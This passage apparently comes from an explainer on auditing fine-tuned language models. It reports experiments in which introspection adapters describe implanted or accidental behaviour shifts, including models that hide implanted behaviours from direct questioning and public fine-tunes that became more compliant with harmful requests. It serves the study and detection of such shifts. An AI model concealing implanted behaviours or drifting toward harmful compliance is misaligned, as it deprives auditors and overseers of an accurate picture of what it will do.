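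With the same training data, accuracy on held-out behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 percent at every size. Shenoy and colleagues think model size accounts for most of their improvement over Diff Interpretation Tuning.

They also varied the number of categories in training, which is one meaning of task diversity. Going from one category to seven raised accuracy on held-out behaviours of the kinds used in training from 20.5 to 64.4 percent. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9 percent with one category to 10 percent with five and then levelled off. The number of behaviours within each category mattered much less. For the 70-billion-weight model, an adapter trained on 40 percent of the behaviours did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all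 of them.

Adding a category of training copies could also lower accuracy. When Shenoy and colleagues included 100 copies with benign roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, the 70-billion-weight model's average accuracy on AuditBench fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to describe anything harmful. A prior learned from the training copies would likewise shift toward harmless behaviours.

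### Behaviour that nobody implanted

When researchers split a list of implanted behaviours at random, the held-out ones are exchangeable with the training ones, and the swap argument applies. Auditors usually worry about behaviours that nobody implanted deliberately. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as ordinary customer-service conversations, can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

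Such a model differs from the implanted ones in ways that could matter to an adapter. Whoever implants a behaviour starts with a sentence that describes it, then builds a dataset in which many examples show it clearly. A side effect may be faint, vary between subjects and have no neat description. The fine-tuning data are about something else, so the largest changes to the weights may be unrelated to the side effect. Nobody knows the correct answer until someone tests the model. The accidental case may therefore not be exchangeable with the implanted ones. If so, adding more implanted behaviours to the training set wouldn't help, just as collecting more handwriting samples from office workers wouldn't show how children write.

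An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues shows how much the origin of a deliberately implanted behaviour can matter. They first added two AuditBench behaviours to a model after training the adapter, which described them in 22 and 26 percent of answers. They then started with a model that already had the behaviours and trained the adapter on fine-tuned copies of it. Every copy had the behaviour, but no training description mentioned it, and the adapter described the behaviours in only 8 and 10 percent of answers. Direct questioning without an adapter never revealed them.

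### 213 public models

In August 2026, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested adapters on models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*). They downloaded 213 of these models, all versions of Qwen3-14B or Gemma3-12B, from the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

Each fine-tuned model received 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Another AI model scored every response from 1 (no harmful compliance) to 5. A model's shift in a category is its average score minus the original model's, so a positive shift means that fine-tuning made it riskier. The adapter then had to report this shift without seeing the responses. Some of the 213 developers may have wanted their models to refuse less, but nobody had implanted the behaviours for an audit.

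Yoshida and colleagues also changed the adapter's design. Let x be the input to one layer of the network, W₀ the layer's original weights and Δh what fine-tuning adds to its output. With a standard adapter, the layer outputs

W₀x + Δh + BAx,

where A and B are the adapter's weights. The adapter's own term depends only on x, so it has no direct access to what fine-tuning changed at that layer. The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter instead gives

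W₀x + B[A₁W₀x ; A₂Δh],

leaving out a rescaling step. It receives the original output and the fine-tuning change as separate inputs, and training determines how to combine them.

Training used nine of the categories and about 80 percent of the models. All models from the same Hugging Face account went into the same part of the split, which prevents near-copies from appearing in both training and testing. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, where the possible answers were safer, unchanged and riskier. The first column gives the score for always choosing the most common training label. The probe is an ordinary classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

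| Test | Commonest label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-Aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new models, familiar categories | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma, new models, familiar categories | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen, familiar models, new categories | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma, familiar models, new categories | 45.0 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, new models, new categories | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
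| Gemma, new models, new categories | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The last two rows are closest to a real audit. In those rows, the standard adapter did worse than always giving the same answer. The Delta-Aware adapter beat that baseline by eight points on Qwen and by less than one on Gemma. Its Gemma score may come mostly from repeating a common label, because it scored 26.3 on a measure that weights all three labels equally, below the 31.3 for random guessing. The Qwen result looks more genuine, because the adapter scored 43.5 on that measure, against 32.5 for random guessing.

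The test is small, however. If the 213 models are split about evenly between Qwen and Gemma, each has roughly ten new models for testing. With four new categories, that makes about 40 shifts to report, so an eight-point lead is a difference of about three shifts.

Yoshida and colleagues also had the adapters write reports of 200 to 300 words on what had changed. Another AI model graded these against reference reports based on the actual responses. In all six tests, both adapters scored higher than direct questioning, and the Delta-Aware adapter scored higher than the standard one. A probe can't produce such a report, which is the main practical reason to prefer an adapter when the two methods are similarly accurate.

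The researchers also trained the adapters in this study on public models whose shifts they had already measured. The results therefore concern transfer from some public fine-tuned models to others. They provide no evidence on whether an adapter trained only on implanted behaviours would detect an accidental one.

### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

A developer might want to know the side effects of fine-tuning a model before doing it. Researchers have tried to train language models to predict these effects, using mildly harmful advice in 100 domains, such as careers and personal finance. They fine-tuned each copy of a model on one domain and recorded its answers to questions from another. They then gave the original model a few examples from the first domain and trained it to predict the copy's answers in the second. Each pair of domains is one task.

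They split the domains in half, trained on the 2,500 pairs within one half, and tested on the other 7,500 pairs, each with at least one held-out domain. For a model with 4 billion weights, the predictions came closer to the true level of harmfulness than those of any simpler method they tried. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, reusing the answers of copies fine-tuned on other domains worked better, because the choice of fine-tuning domain hardly affected that model's answers.

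The researchers describe the held-out domains as in-distribution because they came from the same list as the training domains. The 10,000 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since they all reuse the same 100 domains. A person who has seen that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice could predict most of the rest of the list.

They looked for less predictable effects to test but couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion weights. In the closest case, they fine-tuned a model to give the old German names of cities that now belong to Poland or Russia. When asked, it named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that is too aggressive. A model trained on unrelated domains to predict such effects guessed Belgium and Montenegro.
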